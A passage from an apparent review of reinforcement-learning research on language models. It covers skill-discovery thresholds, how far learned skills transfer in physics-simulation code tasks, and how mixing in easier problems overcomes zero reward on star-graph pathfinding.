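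*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds a threshold of this kind in an artificial world where an agent must learn to change its approach after failing. The result depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action. Below the threshold, training strengthened what the model already did, and above it, the model learned the new action and used it across different rules. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single run could be misleading. The study compares the transition to grokking because it is abrupt and affects many rules at once, but the threshold is for discovering an action and does not involve memorized answers.

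### How far the new skills transferred

A model trained by reinforcement learning could still find a solution that works only on its training problems. Sun and colleagues tested this on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers or gravity. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

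| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70 to 85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50 to 75% |
| Medium | 15 to 50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Combinations of two trained skills | 60 to 70% |
| Special cases with perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the combined problems. The results are good evidence that it learned more than a set of answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code because a program can merge two simulation modules without a new strategy. The periodic cases need a different strategy, which the model did not learn from training on ordinary motion.

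However, the base model could already solve some of the basic bouncing-ball problems, so these runs needed no warm-up. They do not show how far a skill transfers when the model initially solves none of the problems.

### Easier problems and the zero-reward barrier

The warm-up failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for other ways to train a model that earns no reward. Their task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version, in which ten branches of ten nodes each leave the centre.

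Four algorithms failed on the hard graphs: a standard variant of GRPO, two methods that assign credit to individual reasoning steps, and one method that encourages varied attempts so that at least one may succeed. All four worked on small graphs that the model could initially solve about 20% of the time.

The step-by-step methods failed partly because their credit also depends on final success. VinePPO, for example, scores a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. It estimates that chance before and after the step by completing the solution several times from each point. If every completion fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit. The partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment didn't depend on full success, because a program could pass some test cases without passing all of them.

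The second step-by-step method can use a separate, more capable model to complete the solutions. With helpers that solved 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, it gave non-zero credit at least half of the time, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Frequent credit is therefore not enough if it doesn't lead towards correct solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers solved the task too differently from the model being trained.

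Changing the training data worked where changing the algorithm had not. The researchers mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of easier ones and used the standard algorithm:

| Easier graphs added | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5 nodes each | Learned |
| 2 branches, 5 nodes each | Not learned |
| 5 branches, 2 nodes each | Not learned |
| All three kinds | Learned |

When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. When their branches had two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections without searching. In both cases, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, since the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. On graphs with five branches of five nodes, it learned to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another. A model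 trained only on those graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Sun and colleagues found a similar effect with Manufactoria. After training on basic puzzles, the model mastered the main family if it practised a related kind of pattern matching in between, but not if it practised number-comparison puzzles of about equal difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh advise including problems of many difficulties, because it is hard to predict which ones will teach a useful skill. Their evidence comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

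More training can be enough in a grokking run, but these results suggest that at exactly zero reward it helps only if the model happens to succeed. Even then, an occasional success may teach the model almost nothing. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a transformer under simplifying assumptions. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, the initial gradient on a sufficiently long task shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in the task, even if some attempts earn a reward.

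*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can fail to learn some examples even when it earns a positive reward on them, and that the way training assigns the reward does not fully explain these failures.
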